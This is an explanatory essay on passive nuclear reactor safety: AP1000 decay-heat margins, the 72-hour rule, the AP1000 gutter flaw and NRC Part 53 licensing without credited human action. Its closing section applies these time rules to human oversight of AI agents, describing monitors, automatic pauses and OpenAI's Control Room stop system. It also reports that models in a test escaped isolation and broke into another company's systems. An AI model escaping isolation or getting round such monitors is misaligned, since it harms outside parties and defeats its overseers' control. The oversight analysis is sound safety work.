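The batteries that power the depressurisation valves last at least 24 hours, but they run low long before the water does. When their chargers lose AC power, a timer starts, and the protection system opens the valves at about 22 hours, while the batteries can still open them. The valves release steam until the reactor pressure is low enough for water to flow in from the tank by gravity. Westinghouse calls this open-loop cooling because the reactor's own water escapes into the containment. The plant uses the same method after a pipe break, and it needs no operator action for 72 hours.

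Opening the valves also floods part of the containment and leaves the owner with a long outage. Westinghouse aims to keep significant flooding to no more than once in 600 reactor-years. The crew would therefore rather keep the valves closed and the heat exchanger running in a closed loop. To do this, operators switch off the battery loads in the cabinets that would send the signal to open the valves. Under the procedures Waters describes, they may do so only if the plant is clearly heading for a stable shutdown, and they must switch the cabinets back on if conditions get worse.

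The 72 hours without operator action apply to the open loop. The closed loop can also last 72 hours, but only with "limited operator action", the term used in the draft replies. Neither requires the crew to act quickly, because the open loop starts automatically if they do nothing.

The action is odd because the operators block an automatic safety function, which British rules are meant to prevent early in an accident. At Three Mile Island the crew cut back the cooling after four and a half minutes, whereas an AP1000 crew would have most of a day to check the plant first. The crew could still be wrong about the state of the reactor, but could reverse the mistake if somebody noticed it while the batteries still held some charge.

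Operators may have to act sooner if the reactor has a leak. If it loses 38 litres a minute, the most its operating limits allow, tanks of cold make-up water can keep conditions stable for at least ten hours. With a smaller leak, the operators have longer.

### The heat balance for three days

The decay heat released in the first τ seconds after shutdown, for a reactor that had been running for T seconds at power P0, is the integral of the formula:

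E = P0 × (0.0622 / 0.8) × [τ^0.8 + T^0.8 − (τ + T)^0.8]

An AP1000 core that has run for two years produces about 4.15 terajoules of decay heat in the 72 hours after shutdown, all of which the plant has to remove. The reactor makes that much heat in about 1,220 seconds, or roughly 20 minutes, at full power.

Boiling away a kilogram of water that is already at 100 °C takes 2.26 megajoules, and heating it from 25 °C to 100 °C takes another 0.31. The plant would need about 1,800 tonnes of water at 100 °C or 1,600 tonnes at 25 °C. The roof tank holds about 2,900 tonnes, over one and a half times the larger amount.

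Part of the difference is water that runs off the bottom of the vessel without evaporating. A kilogram that only warms up carries away about an eighth as much heat as one that evaporates. Designers also need a generous flow at the start to wet the vessel's very large surface. The rest of the difference comes from caution in the analysis, which has to cover a hotter core than the formula gives, heat already stored in the reactor's water and metal, and unfavourable weather. One of Westinghouse's calculations uses an air temperature of 46 °C day and night.

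However, the roof water does not have to remove the full 4.15 terajoules, because the tank inside the containment absorbs 0.48 terajoules before it produces any steam, and the concrete floors and walls absorb more. This simple heat balance can show that the roof tank is big enough, but not how much of the surplus is real margin.

By hour 72 the decay heat has fallen to about 12 megawatts, and 16 tonnes of water an hour would remove it. One fire engine could easily pump that much, but having enough water is harder, because the next four days would take at least another 1,350 tonnes, nearly as much as the first three days.

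### ESBWR and NuScale

Two other American designs do the same job with different plumbing. The ESBWR, a 4,500-megawatt boiling-water reactor from GE Hitachi, uses isolation condensers in pools above the containment. Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1 also had isolation condensers, but its valves closed when the batteries failed. In the ESBWR, a valve on the return pipe opens if it loses power. After a pipe break, the reactor depressurises and water flows in from pools higher up in the containment.

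GE Hitachi also claims 72 hours in its licensing case for the ESBWR. By the same heat balance, the reactor must boil off 2,100 to 2,400 tonnes of water in that time. The pools vent to the atmosphere, so they have to hold all of this water at the start. In 2016 the ACRS supported a licence for an ESBWR at North Anna in Virginia, but nobody has built one.

NuScale Power claims that its reactor can go indefinitely without operator action, electricity or added water. Its US460 plant has up to six modules of 250 megawatts each in a shared pool. If a module loses its normal cooling, valves open and water circulates by itself between the steam generators and heat exchangers in the pool. In a more serious accident, other valves let steam into a tight steel containment around the reactor, where it condenses on walls that the pool keeps cool. The NRC reviews these systems in *Engineered Safety Features*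 and *Reactor Coolant System and Connecting Systems*, which cover the application as NuScale revised it in April 2025.

The claim is easier to believe for a small reactor. One module needs to boil off only 120 to 135 tonnes of water in three days. After 30 days its decay heat is at most about 0.4 megawatts, since the formula overestimates it by then, whereas an AP1000 would still be producing over five megawatts. NuScale argues that air can remove the module's remaining heat once the pool has boiled down.

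| Design | Heat output | Claimed period | Where the heat goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP1000 | 3,400 MW | 72 hours | Through the steel containment into water and air outside |
| ESBWR | 4,500 MW | 72 hours | Into pools that boil to the atmosphere |
| NuScale US460 | 250 MW per module | Unlimited | Into a shared pool, then air |

### Where the 72 hours came from

The 72-hour figure came from the utilities that would buy the reactors. In the early 1990s their research institute, EPRI, set out what American power companies wanted from the next generation of reactors. One of its main requirements was that passive systems should work for 72 hours without operator action or outside help. James Taylor, the NRC's executive director, presented this requirement to the commissioners as a given in 1994. *Policy and Technical Issues Associated with the Regulatory Treatment of Non-Safety Systems* (Taylor,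 1994) explains at length what should follow from the 72-hour figure but does not derive it.

To accept the idea, the staff had to give up an expectation in its older guidance that safety-grade equipment could bring a reactor to cold shutdown within 36 hours. For a pressurised-water reactor, cold shutdown meant 93 °C. A passive system that transfers heat to a tank of boiling water cannot cool the reactor below water's boiling point, so EPRI proposed 216 °C (420 °F) as a safe resting state instead. The staff agreed on the condition that ordinary pumps would be available to complete the cooldown, because the reactor must be cold for people to inspect and repair it.

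The staff also worried that the pools would be dry after three days. When the commissioners approved the position, they asked the staff not to treat 72 hours as the only basis for deciding how a plant must refill its pools. In *Policy and Technical Issues Associated with the Regulatory Treatment of Non-Safety Systems*, Taylor (1995) answered that a plant would need no refilling equipment if it could keep enough water in the pool by itself. Taylor's example was a closed loop in which steam condenses and runs back, the feature that later caused problems for the AP1000.

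Operators in a passive plant still need breathable air during the 72 hours when they don't have to act. EPRI proposed using bottled air to hold the control room at a slight overpressure for that period, so that radioactive air could not leak in. The staff pointed out that analysts typically assume an accident lasts 30 days, and accepted the bottled air only if the plant also had connections for portable supplies to use afterwards. It also had reservations about limiting the control room to five people for three days.

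### Day three to day seven, and after

The 72 hours depend on passive systems with which there was little experience. Passive plants also have ordinary pumps, coolers and diesel generators, which the crew would normally use first. Designers take no credit for this equipment in the analysis of design-basis accidents, so it does not have to meet the full safety standards. The NRC did not want to leave it unregulated, because uncertainty about the passive systems makes the backup more valuable. It agreed with EPRI on a compromise called the regulatory treatment of non-safety systems.

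NRC's *Regulatory Treatment of Nonsafety Systems for Passive Advanced Light Water Reactors* (2014) brings equipment under this oversight if the plant relies on it for any of five purposes:

- meeting NRC requirements for events beyond the design basis, such as a station blackout;
- keeping the plant safe from hour 72 to the end of day seven, and dealing with earthquakes;
- keeping the chance of core damage below one in 10,000 a year, and of a large release below one in a million;
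- keeping the containment intact in a severe accident;
- preventing harmful interactions between the active and passive systems.

For the third purpose, the designer reruns the plant's risk model without the ordinary backup systems. If the passive systems alone meet both targets, this test puts none of the backups under oversight. Otherwise, the designer adds equipment back to the model until the plant meets both targets, and that equipment becomes subject to oversight.

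The second purpose sets the timetable. Between hour 72 and day seven, the plant must rely on equipment and supplies already on site, which may include mobile pumps. It may count on deliveries only after the seventh day. The equipment must be ready to connect, and the owner must protect it from floods, hurricanes and tornadoes. It must also work after the worst earthquake in the design basis, but the NRC mainly checks whether it is anchored strongly enough and whether anything could fall on it. The NRC does not require dynamic qualification to show that the pumps themselves survive the shaking. Owners must test the equipment periodically and repair it within a set time if it breaks.

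After 72 hours the safety case relies on people again, but EPRI's requirements allow only "simple, unambiguous operator actions" and easily arranged outside help. For the AP1000, the main job is to refill the roof tank at a rate of a few hundred tonnes a day. This is much more forgiving than shedding battery loads within 96 minutes, as in the earlier blackout example, because a crew could spend a whole day working out what to do and still have two days left.

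### Shorter rules in Europe

European rules that run for hours are harder to compare, because each removes a different kind of help.

| Rule | Period | What the plant must do without |
|---|---|---|
| STUK, rare external events | 8 hours | Vehicles on the site, for reactor cooling |
| EUR, severe accidents | 12 hours, with a target of 24 | Operator action to keep the containment intact |
| EPRI, passive plants | 72 hours | Operator action and outside help |
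| NRC, passive plants | 7 days | Equipment and supplies from off the site |

The Finnish rule lets operators work from the control room throughout the eight hours, but it would rule out a plan that relied on towing a generator into place by hour six. The power companies' 12 hours apply after the core has begun to melt, when the containment has to withstand more than steam. An AP1000 would easily meet the Finnish time limit if its passive systems worked, but its 72-hour claim is about preventing core damage, so it is little help in judging whether the plant would meet the power companies' rule.

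### Weak forces and stuck valves

A passive system has no pump that can fail, but it also has less pressure to drive the flow. In a loop ten metres tall, with water at 300 °C on one side and 100 °C on the other, the difference in weight produces a pressure of about a quarter of a bar. When the hot side has cooled to 216 °C, the pressure is only a tenth of a bar. By comparison, a high-pressure emergency pump in an older plant can deliver around 100 bar.

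This matters most for check valves, which let water through in one direction and have no motor, so the flow has to push them open. In an ordinary plant, the pump will usually force a stuck valve open, but in a passive plant, gravity may not be strong enough.

Regulators had mostly treated check valves as passive parts, reliable enough that analysts did not have to assume one would fail. Taylor cited an IAEA paper that put their failure rate at between 3 in a million and 3 in 100,000 per hour, with a test about once a year. At those rates, a valve has a roughly 1% to 12% chance of being stuck when an accident happens. For a truly passive part, the chance would be 1 in 25,000 or less. The NRC therefore decided that designers of passive plants must assume a check valve can fail, unless they show that the particular valve fails no more than about once in 10,000 years.

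EPRI objected that good design and testing would make the valves reliable enough. Commissioner Gail de Planque added that the extra valves and pipes might create new ways to fail. Both points have some merit, and the staff promised to look at each layout. But if two parallel valves each stick 1% of the time and fail independently, they block the flow only once in 10,000 demands, so a second path usually improves reliability far more than the added complexity reduces it.

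Westinghouse changed some of the hardware too. *Regulatory Treatment of Non-Safety Systems*, a chapter of the NRC's AP1000 evaluation, reports that the check valves on the make-up tanks are normally open, so no force is needed to open them. Other check valves have little pressure across them in normal operation. Westinghouse and the NRC also ran large tests of the whole cooling process. The NRC concluded that this work had reduced but not eliminated the uncertainty about how the water and steam would behave.

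The depressurisation valves must also open, and they need battery power to do so. "Passive" here means that the plant needs no continuous power to move its water, but a few valves must still change position once, at the right time.

### The water that did not all come back

The AP1000's most instructive problem involved the gutter that returns water to the tank around its heat exchanger. The heat exchanger works only while water covers enough of its tubes, and the tank boils for days. If no water returned, the tank would lose about 1,630 of its 2,100 tonnes by hour 72 and be empty after about four days. The table uses the decay heat formula and invented return rates to show how much the return matters.

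| Share of the steam that returns as water | Lost in 3 days | Lost in 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 160 tonnes | 530 tonnes |
| 80% | 330 tonnes | 1,060 tonnes |
| 70% | 490 tonnes | 1,580 tonnes |
| None | 1,630 tonnes | All of it |

The NRC certified the current version of the design in December 2011, with documents stating that the heat exchanger could keep the reactor safely shut down "indefinitely". Westinghouse had calculated the first ten hours of the accident, assuming that a constant share of the steam would return. It inferred from the slow loss of water that cooling could last 40 days or more. Bott and Haas had noticed in 1979 that safety analyses often stopped too early to show what the plant would need later, and Westinghouse's analysis had the same weakness.

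During detailed design, Westinghouse found that the losses were larger than it had assumed and changed over time. Some steam stays in the air and pressurises the containment, and some condenses on floors and walls that don't drain to the tank. Water also drips from the middle of the dome and splashes off weld seams and small plates that hold sensor cables. More is lost at the entrance to the gutter.

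In January 2013 the company confirmed that it had to change the standard design. It turned the crane girder and a stiffener, which both ring the vessel, into extra gutters by plugging their drain holes and running pipes from them to the tank. It also improved the original gutter and removed many of the cable plates. With these changes, the calculated temperature reaches 216 °C after 34.6 hours, within the 36-hour commitment.

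The word "indefinitely" had to be removed from the description of the heat exchanger. McCree (2016), in *Staff Statement in Support of the Uncontested Hearing*, told the NRC's commissioners that the heat exchanger now had a safety-related period of 72 hours and a design goal of 14 days. The 14-day goal is not a safety requirement, and reaching it depends on someone refilling the roof tank after the third day.

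Westinghouse's main defence was that the plant had been safe all along. It argued that the 216 °C figure is a commitment, not a safety limit, so a somewhat hotter reactor would do no harm, and that the open loop was always available as a backup. It estimated that a weak heat exchanger would make the crew use that backup about once in a million reactor-years. Small pipe breaks would require the same valves 500 times as often.

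The first part of this defence is convincing. The estimate is less convincing, because it multiplies the chances of losing the grid, both diesel generators failing, power staying off for over a day, and decay heat being unusually high. One natural disaster could cause the first three together. At Fukushima, the earthquake cut off the grid, and the tsunami then disabled the diesel generators.

The NRC staff accepted the new design after checking the calculations. But the 36-hour figure came from an analysis that was more realistic than a design-basis analysis. According to Duke Energy, which wanted to build two AP1000s in Levy County, Florida, the staff therefore thought that listing the figure among the safety design bases would "misrepresent" what the plant could do. The ACRS agreed that the AP1000 needed this change and four others to work as intended. It also asked the staff to consider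 what the errors implied for quality assurance in future designs.

One of the other four concerned the operators' three days in the control room. Westinghouse had not accounted for some sources of heat, and if the normal ventilation failed while other equipment still had power, the room would have become too hot for people to work properly. The solution was to switch off some of that equipment.

None of this disproves the 72-hour claim, because the open loop did not depend on the gutter. But it counts against any claim of a longer period that rests on a short calculation. The heat exchanger had no moving parts, but how long it could work still depended on drain holes and cable plates that neither the designer nor the regulator had examined closely enough before certification.

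### Experience up to 2026

Six AP1000s are in operation. Four are in China and started up in 2018 and 2019. The other two, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, are the only ones in the United States (Dalton, 2026, *US NRC Approves Exemption Request For Westinghouse AP1000 Design Certification*). By December 2026 the six had run for a total of about 38 reactor-years.

This is too short to test the claim. By Westinghouse's figures, a reactor loses outside power about once in eight years and both diesel generators fail about once in 48 attempts, so a full blackout would happen at any one reactor about once in 400 years. The chance that one of the six would have had a blackout by now is about 9%, and most blackouts would end long before hour 22. Unplanned shutdowns can show whether the heat exchanger's valves open and water starts to circulate, but not how much of that water is still coming back on the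 third day.

Westinghouse is preparing to renew the design's certification, and in July 2026 the NRC exempted the company from the usual limits on when it could apply. The renewed version will draw on what Westinghouse learned at Vogtle.

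## Reactors licensed without any credited human action

AP1000 operators have three days before someone must refill the roof tank. Under new American rules called Part 53, the NRC can license a reactor that relies on no human action to control an accident. eCFR's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026) calls such a plant a self-reliant-mitigation facility. Every other plant under Part 53 is an "interaction-dependent-mitigation facility". The NRC decides which class a plant belongs to when it approves the operating licence.

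A 2019 law gave the NRC until the end of 2027 to write licensing rules that would suit any kind of reactor. The agency finished more than a year early, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). The rules took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) notes that companies can still use the older licensing routes instead.

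### The five criteria

A self-reliant plant has to meet all five criteria in section 53.800, which eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* sets out in full. In plainer words, they are:

1. The plant meets the radiation and risk limits without relying on people to mitigate the event. In a design-basis accident, for example, someone at the edge of the area the plant controls may receive no more than 25 rem in any two hours.
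2. The plant's risk analysis gives acceptable results without human action.
3. The designer lists the functions needed for safety and what performs each one. None of them may depend on a credited human action.
4. The plant's response to an accident relies only on features that credible human errors cannot disable and that do not credibly need manual operation when equipment fails.
5. The plant has adequate defence in depth without any important human action.

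Under the second criterion, an analyst could assume that every operator action in the risk model fails, rather than estimating how often operators fail, and check whether the results are still acceptable. Part 53 gives no numerical risk target for this, so the applicant has to propose risk measures and limits that the NRC will accept.

The NRC softened the fifth criterion after consulting the public. NRC (2026), which contains the agency's replies to 152 submissions on Part 53, describes a commenter's worry that every layer of defence would have to be independent of people, which the commenter called excessive and probably impractical. The NRC partly agreed, because it did not want to discourage extra protection from operators. Operators may add a layer of defence, but the plant must have enough layers without them. A designer can't rely on a single engineered cooling system with an operator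 as its only backup.

### Human error and broken equipment

A plant that is safe when people do nothing may still be vulnerable to their mistakes. The fourth criterion covers errors of commission, such as switching off a pump that the core needs, and errors of omission, such as forgetting to reopen a valve after a test. It also excludes designs in which a credible equipment failure would require someone to do the equipment's job by hand.

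At Three Mile Island, operators could cut back the emergency cooling, and they had to close a second valve when the relief valve stuck open. Either weakness would disqualify a plant from being licensed without credited human action.

This criterion is much stricter than the single-error condition in ANS-58.8, because the designer also has to consider any credible series of wrong actions. The AP1000 would probably have trouble meeting it, because its operators can switch off the cabinets that open the depressurisation valves. The designer would have to prevent them from doing so at the wrong time, or show that the core would survive the mistake.

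Part 53 suggests complying through inherent characteristics, such as heat flowing out through a vessel wall, or through "engineered protections against human failures". Tom Gurdziel, a commenter, asked the NRC to add digital software and controls, but it refused because it wanted "highly robust mechanisms". Elsewhere in its replies, the NRC lets applicants decide whether to meet the criteria through automation, inherent characteristics or another method. The two answers are compatible if software may run safety equipment but does not by itself count as protection against human error. An applicant with a heavily automated design would still want to settle this with the NRC early.

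The word "credible" is also open to dispute, because the definitions in Part 53 don't include it. Suppose a plant needs a pump once in 100 years and has two, each of which fails once in 100 attempts. If they fail independently, someone would have to start a pump by hand about once in a million years. An applicant could reasonably say that isn't credible, but a reviewer might doubt that the pumps fail independently. When another commenter, Romney Duffey, asked how much redundancy and diversity would be acceptable, the NRC replied that it would have to judge separately whether each design's defence in depth was adequate.

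### A design that could pass

A hypothetical small reactor produces 10 megawatts of heat and has its fuel embedded in ten tonnes of graphite. It constantly loses 50 kilowatts, half a percent of its output, through the vessel wall to air rising outside by natural circulation. The designer accepts this loss so that no valve has to open in an accident. The control rods drop under gravity when electrical power fails.

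By the decay heat formula used earlier, the fuel produces more than 50 kilowatts for about 19 hours after shutdown. About 1.1 gigajoules of surplus heat builds up in that time, enough to warm the graphite by roughly 70 °C. The reactor then cools for as long as air can reach the vessel. If the fuel can tolerate the extra 70 °C, no human action is needed at any point.

The designer still has to consider what people could do wrong. Someone might leave covers on the air inlets after maintenance, so the vessel needs enough separate openings to stay cool with several blocked. The inlets should not have dampers that an operator could close. A mechanical lock could prevent an operator from raising the control rods again too soon. If one rod sticks, the others must be able to shut the reactor down without anyone cranking it into place.

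This approach gets harder as reactors get bigger, because a larger vessel has less surface for each megawatt the core produces. To lose the same share of its heat, a 3,000-megawatt reactor would have to shed 15 megawatts through the vessel wall.

### A tank that runs dry on day four

A hypothetical 300-megawatt reactor passes its decay heat to a tank holding 170 tonnes of water at 25 °C. Boiling removes the heat without pumps or power, but the tank runs dry after about 92 hours, so a worker has to connect a hose and refill it before then.

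On a plain reading, this design fails section 53.800. Cooling depends on a human action, and forgetting the hose would be an error of omission that disables it. The long wait before the hose is needed makes the mistake less likely, but the section has no exception for actions needed only after a long wait.

The section doesn't specify how far into an accident the criteria apply. Part 53 requires applicants to analyse design-basis accidents until the plant reaches a "safe stable end state", and other events until a "defined end state", but it defines neither term. The applicant could propose the plant's condition at hour 72 as the end state, when the reactor is shut down, the fuel is cool and the tank still holds about 30 tonnes. The refill would then fall outside the analysis.

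One of the NRC's replies gives this argument some support. The agency wrote that the design must reach a defined end state with no credited human action, and that any human action after this point would be "beyond the intent" of the criteria. But it also rejected fixed time limits, calling them arbitrary unless the plant reaches its end state within them. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) had warned that few plants could meet a requirement with no time limit. It suggested that a plant should qualify if it needed no operator for seven days, and also proposed 72 hours. The choice between the two would decide this case, because the tank lasts longer than 72 hours but less than seven days.

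The applicant would have a case, but the NRC should refuse to class this plant as self-reliant for two reasons. First, a reactor with 20 hours of water left is hardly "stable" in the ordinary sense, although this argument is weaker for events where the rules use only the word "defined". Second, Part 53 requires every plant to be capable of long-term cooling after any analysed event. If this cooling depends on the worker's help, the worker is performing a safety function, which the third criterion forbids.

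A bigger tank would only postpone the problem. Cooling the reactor for 30 days would take about 700 tonnes of water, and the fuel would still be producing up to 0.5 megawatts when the water ran out. It would be better to add a surface that can shed about one megawatt directly to the air, which would be enough to cool the reactor without the tank by hour 92.

### A licence that comes with the job

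If a plant qualifies, its operators do not need individual licences. Part 53 itself grants a general licence to anyone who holds an operating job at the plant and meets the conditions. The table compares these "generally licensed reactor operators" with operators at other Part 53 plants.

| | Interaction-dependent plant | Self-reliant plant |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Individual, renewed every six years | General, with no application or renewal |
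| Ranks | Operators and senior operators | One rank, whose members may direct each other |
| Medical examination | Every two years | No special requirement |
| Initial examination | NRC approves each one in advance | NRC approves the program and may observe |
| Staying proficient | Simulator time does not count | Simulator time may count |
| Staffing plan | Human factors analysis must justify the number of operators | Enough operators to monitor the reactors continually, with someone always responsible |

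General licensees must still follow drug and alcohol rules, and the NRC can suspend them individually. The plant sends the NRC a list of their names once a year.

New York State opposed the new class of operators and wanted them to have licences and medical checks similar to those of other reactor operators. The NRC answered that they do hold a licence and need less oversight because they have little effect on safety. Other commenters thought the rules were still too burdensome. One wanted to drop the special simulator requirements, and NEI doubted that the new class would save much work. The NRC estimated the savings at about $2 million per plant. It kept its approval of the training programs, partly because the law requires uniform conditions for licensing operators.

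The NRC's answer to New York is reasonable if the plant really is self-reliant. But the designer argues this mostly from analysis done before the plant runs, and the AP1000's gutter problem shows that such analysis can miss problems. If an accident exposed a similar mistake, the operators would have to improvise, and their fitness and examinations would have had less outside scrutiny. Part 53 reduces this risk by requiring every plant to have engineering help available for situations that training and procedures don't cover. The licensee must also ensure that the plant continues to meet the five criteria.

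### What people still do

Operators at a self-reliant plant keep a long list of duties under Part 53. They must be able to:

- shut the reactor down from wherever they need to;
- understand plant data and evaluate an emergency;
- carry out their part of the emergency plan and notify local, state, tribal and federal authorities;
- send operations and maintenance staff where they are needed and direct their work;
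- control maintenance and changes to the plant's configuration;
- keep the plant within its operating limits and its limits on radioactive releases, and decide whether equipment is fit for service.

The shutdown duty resembles the "optional" actions in the 1970s draft of the American standard. An operator's early shutdown may prevent trouble, but the safety analysis must not rely on it.

A licensed operator must also directly supervise refuelling while the reactor is shut down, and can have no other duties during that time. In an emergency, the plant may depart from its licence conditions if the public needs immediate protection and no permitted action would obviously work as well. An operator must approve the departure first, even at a plant whose safety analysis credits no operator action.

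Michael Keller of Hybrid Power Technologies wanted the rules to go further and require every shift to have a manager with authority over the whole plant. Keller argued that poor management had contributed to early nuclear accidents. The NRC rejected his proposal as "overly restrictive" and will instead review each plant's division of responsibilities.

### Operating from somewhere else

Part 53 does not require operators to be at the reactor, but the design must let them shut it down immediately from wherever they work. At a self-reliant plant, they must also receive the plant's operating data and be able to send staff promptly and carry out their emergency duties at once. The NRC reviews these arrangements through the plant's staffing plan and its "concept of operations", which describes what people and automation each do.

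The draft required the shutdown capability only at self-reliant plants. A commenter pointed out that operators at other plants might also work off-site, and the NRC extended the requirement to both classes. A broken communications link would remove this capability, so a designer would probably make the reactor shut down automatically if it lost contact.

NEI asked the NRC to let one control centre run reactors at several sites. The agency replied that an operator may be licensed for several reactors belonging to the same company, even if they are far apart. It would not license operators for a reactor model in general, because companies may use different procedures and training. Part 53 sets no maximum number of reactors per operator, so the company has to show that its staff can monitor all of its reactors.

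The rules also let a reactor adjust its power automatically in response to a grid signal, without an operator approving each change. An operator, an automated control system, or a protection system must be able to refuse an unsafe demand immediately. If the protection system does this, its limits must be tighter than ordinary reactor protection requires.

### NuScale's earlier route

The older rules set a minimum number of licensed operators for each shift, and a company that wants fewer must justify an exception. Large plants also have a shift technical advisor, a position created after Three Mile Island to help the crew recognise and diagnose unusual events. The NRC accepted that NuScale's design does not need this advisor. NEI attributed the decision to the design's lower reliance on operators, to analysis and testing of the operators' tasks, and to better operator qualifications.

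NuScale's case was therefore partly about how well its crew could perform. An applicant for a self-reliant plant has to show that safety does not depend on the crew's performance, which is harder to prove but brings much broader regulatory relief. A Part 53 applicant that can't show this may still propose a small crew and justify its size with human factors analysis.

NEI wanted to use the NuScale precedent to relax the requirement for engineering help as well. The NRC replied that this help serves a different purpose from the old advisor's. The engineer doesn't have to be on shift or even on site, but must be available to the operators and have a relevant degree or a professional engineer's licence.

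### The microreactor rules in late 2026

The NRC has also proposed rules, Part 57, for microreactors (very small reactors, some transportable) and other reactors with similarly low risks. NRC's *Proposed Part 57* lists remote and autonomous operation among the design options. Plants could have fewer operators, and those whose safety doesn't depend on operator action could have their own fitness-for-duty programs. Inspectors would make targeted visits instead of being stationed at the site. According to POWER Magazine, one licensed operator could oversee a whole fleet.

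Pillsbury dates the proposal to 1 May 2026. The public had until 15 June to comment, and Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* says the NRC specifically asked for views on remote and autonomous operation, among other subjects. No final version of the rules had appeared by late November. Until one does, a company that wants to run a reactor remotely can apply under Part 53.

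A different rule, which the NRC finalised in October, may help such a company prove its case. It lets applicants use test data from demonstration reactors run under the Department of Energy or the Department of War, according to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). If a demonstration reactor cooled itself after a shutdown with nobody intervening, its developer could offer the test as evidence that a commercial version would do the same. The developer would have to identify any differences between the two reactors in design, site or hazards that could affect safety.

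## Applying the time rules to human oversight of AI

Companies that run AI systems also have to decide which safety jobs they can leave to people. A person may approve an AI agent's plan, watch its work or be able to stop it. An agent carries out tasks by itself, for example by running programs and changing files, and it may take hundreds of actions while the person is still trying to understand one.

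People in the industry already compare AI with nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes structured safety documents for training runs, but concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for nuclear power. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, likening a proposed waiting period to "a control rod". Neither comparison covers how long a person needs to respond to an alarm. The rule described below is therefore a new application of the nuclear method, and neither company has proposed it.

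### The parts of a time rule

Most parts of the nuclear rules have a plausible equivalent:

| Nuclear rule | Equivalent for an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Design-basis events | A written list of harmful things the agent could do with its access |
| Limits on temperature, pressure and radiation | Limits on harm, such as a number of lost records or a sum of money |
| First indication to the operator | An alert that reaches a reviewer |
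| Time available | The time from the alert to the last moment at which a stop order keeps the harm within the limit |
| Time required | The time reviewers take, in unannounced tests, to notice the alert, diagnose the problem and order a stop |
| Protection system | Equipment that blocks or pauses the agent, and that the agent cannot change |
| Safe, stable state | The agent has stopped, it has lost its access, and its unfinished work does no harm |
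| Grace period | A set time after the alert during which the safety case may not count on any reviewer |

For every harm on the list, the company would have to show that the damage stays within the limit even if nobody responds to the alert for, say, 30 minutes. After those 30 minutes, it could count on a reviewer to act, but only if it assumed a response time it had measured, plus a margin for slower people.

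A reviewer who understood the problem sooner could still stop the agent at once. The British distinction between starting and stopping a safety system also works well for AI agents. Anyone on duty could pause the agent, but nobody could switch off an automatic block while the condition that triggered it persisted. The rule for overrides is stricter because a mistaken override lets the harm continue, whereas an unnecessary pause usually wastes a few hours of work.

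The 30-minute figure has no special significance for AI. A reviewer who sees one clear alert and has one possible response is in much the same position as ONR's crane driver, so a shorter period could be justified. Someone who has to read thousands of lines of code to find out what an agent has done may need hours.

### An agent that deletes the wrong records

Suppose a company uses an agent to clean up a customer database. The agent misreads an instruction and starts deleting records that the company needs, at 600 a minute. The company could reconstruct up to 6,000 records from other documents, so it sets that as the limit. An alert reaches a reviewer after 1 minute. The reviewer takes 3 minutes to open it, 12 to work out that the deletions are wrong, and 1 to order a stop. The agent stops 35 seconds after the order, a figure taken from OpenAI's research systems. The other numbers are invented.

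| Minute | What happens | Records lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent starts deleting the wrong records | 0 |
| 1 | The reviewer gets an alert | 600 |
| 9.4 | Last moment at which a stop order would be in time | 5,650 |
| 10 | The losses reach the limit | 6,000 |
| 16 | The reviewer understands the problem | 9,600 |
| 17 | The reviewer orders a stop | 10,200 |
| 17.6 | The agent stops | 10,550 |

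The time available is 8.4 minutes and the time required is 16, so even a competent, attentive reviewer gives the order 7.6 minutes too late. A stop button that worked instantly would save only 350 records.

With a 30-minute grace period, the company could not count on the reviewer starting to act before minute 31. The agent would then stop at minute 32.6, after deleting 19,550 records. The table shows how design changes would affect that result.

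| Change | Records lost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The stop order works instantly | 19,200 | Fails |
| The alert also pauses the agent automatically | 950 | Passes |
| The database accepts at most 180 deletions a minute | 5,865 | Passes |
| The database keeps deleted records for 24 hours | None permanently | Passes, if the agent cannot empty the store |

The last option is the best because it works even if the monitoring system misses the deletions. In that case, the automatic pause would never happen, and the slower agent would reach the limit after 33 minutes without anyone knowing. If the database kept the deleted records, somebody would have a day to notice they were missing. The IAEA similarly prefers reactor features that make a fault harmless.

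Clearer alerts might cut the diagnosis from 12 minutes to two. The reviewer would then stop the agent after 4,550 lost records, within the limit, but the company still could not claim credit for the reviewer's action under the 30-minute rule. The rule seems harsh for such a simple task. The company could argue for a shorter period if it had tested enough reviewers, including some who were busy with other alerts.

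### How OpenAI stops a job

OpenAI changed its procedures for stopping its models several times in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, models in an internal cybersecurity test got past their isolation controls and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a procedure in which the monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams after the most serious alerts. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

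Requiring staff to stop the model if they are still unsure after 30 minutes is a good default. But during a nuclear grace period, automatic systems protect the plant while operators decide what to do, whereas here the model could keep running while staff decided. OpenAI also aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging activity, so an hour could pass before anyone had to pause the model.

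In November the company described a faster system for its research jobs in OpenAI's *Control Room*. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how it works:

1. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model in training.
2. If it finds a problem, it raises an alarm or pauses the job itself, depending on the risk.
3. To stop a job, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
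4. The next time the job asks the model for output, the system checks whether it still has permission and refuses if it does not.

The delay is at most 35 seconds, because the system stores permissions for a short time before checking them again. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the system refuses all requests for output from the jobs it covers. Control rods work on the same principle when they fall into a reactor after the power fails.

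OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out the wider approach, which the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 summarises in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Frontier models now train without an internet connection. If the monitoring system detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, it stops the job automatically, so OpenAI no longer relies on a person to act first against this hazard.

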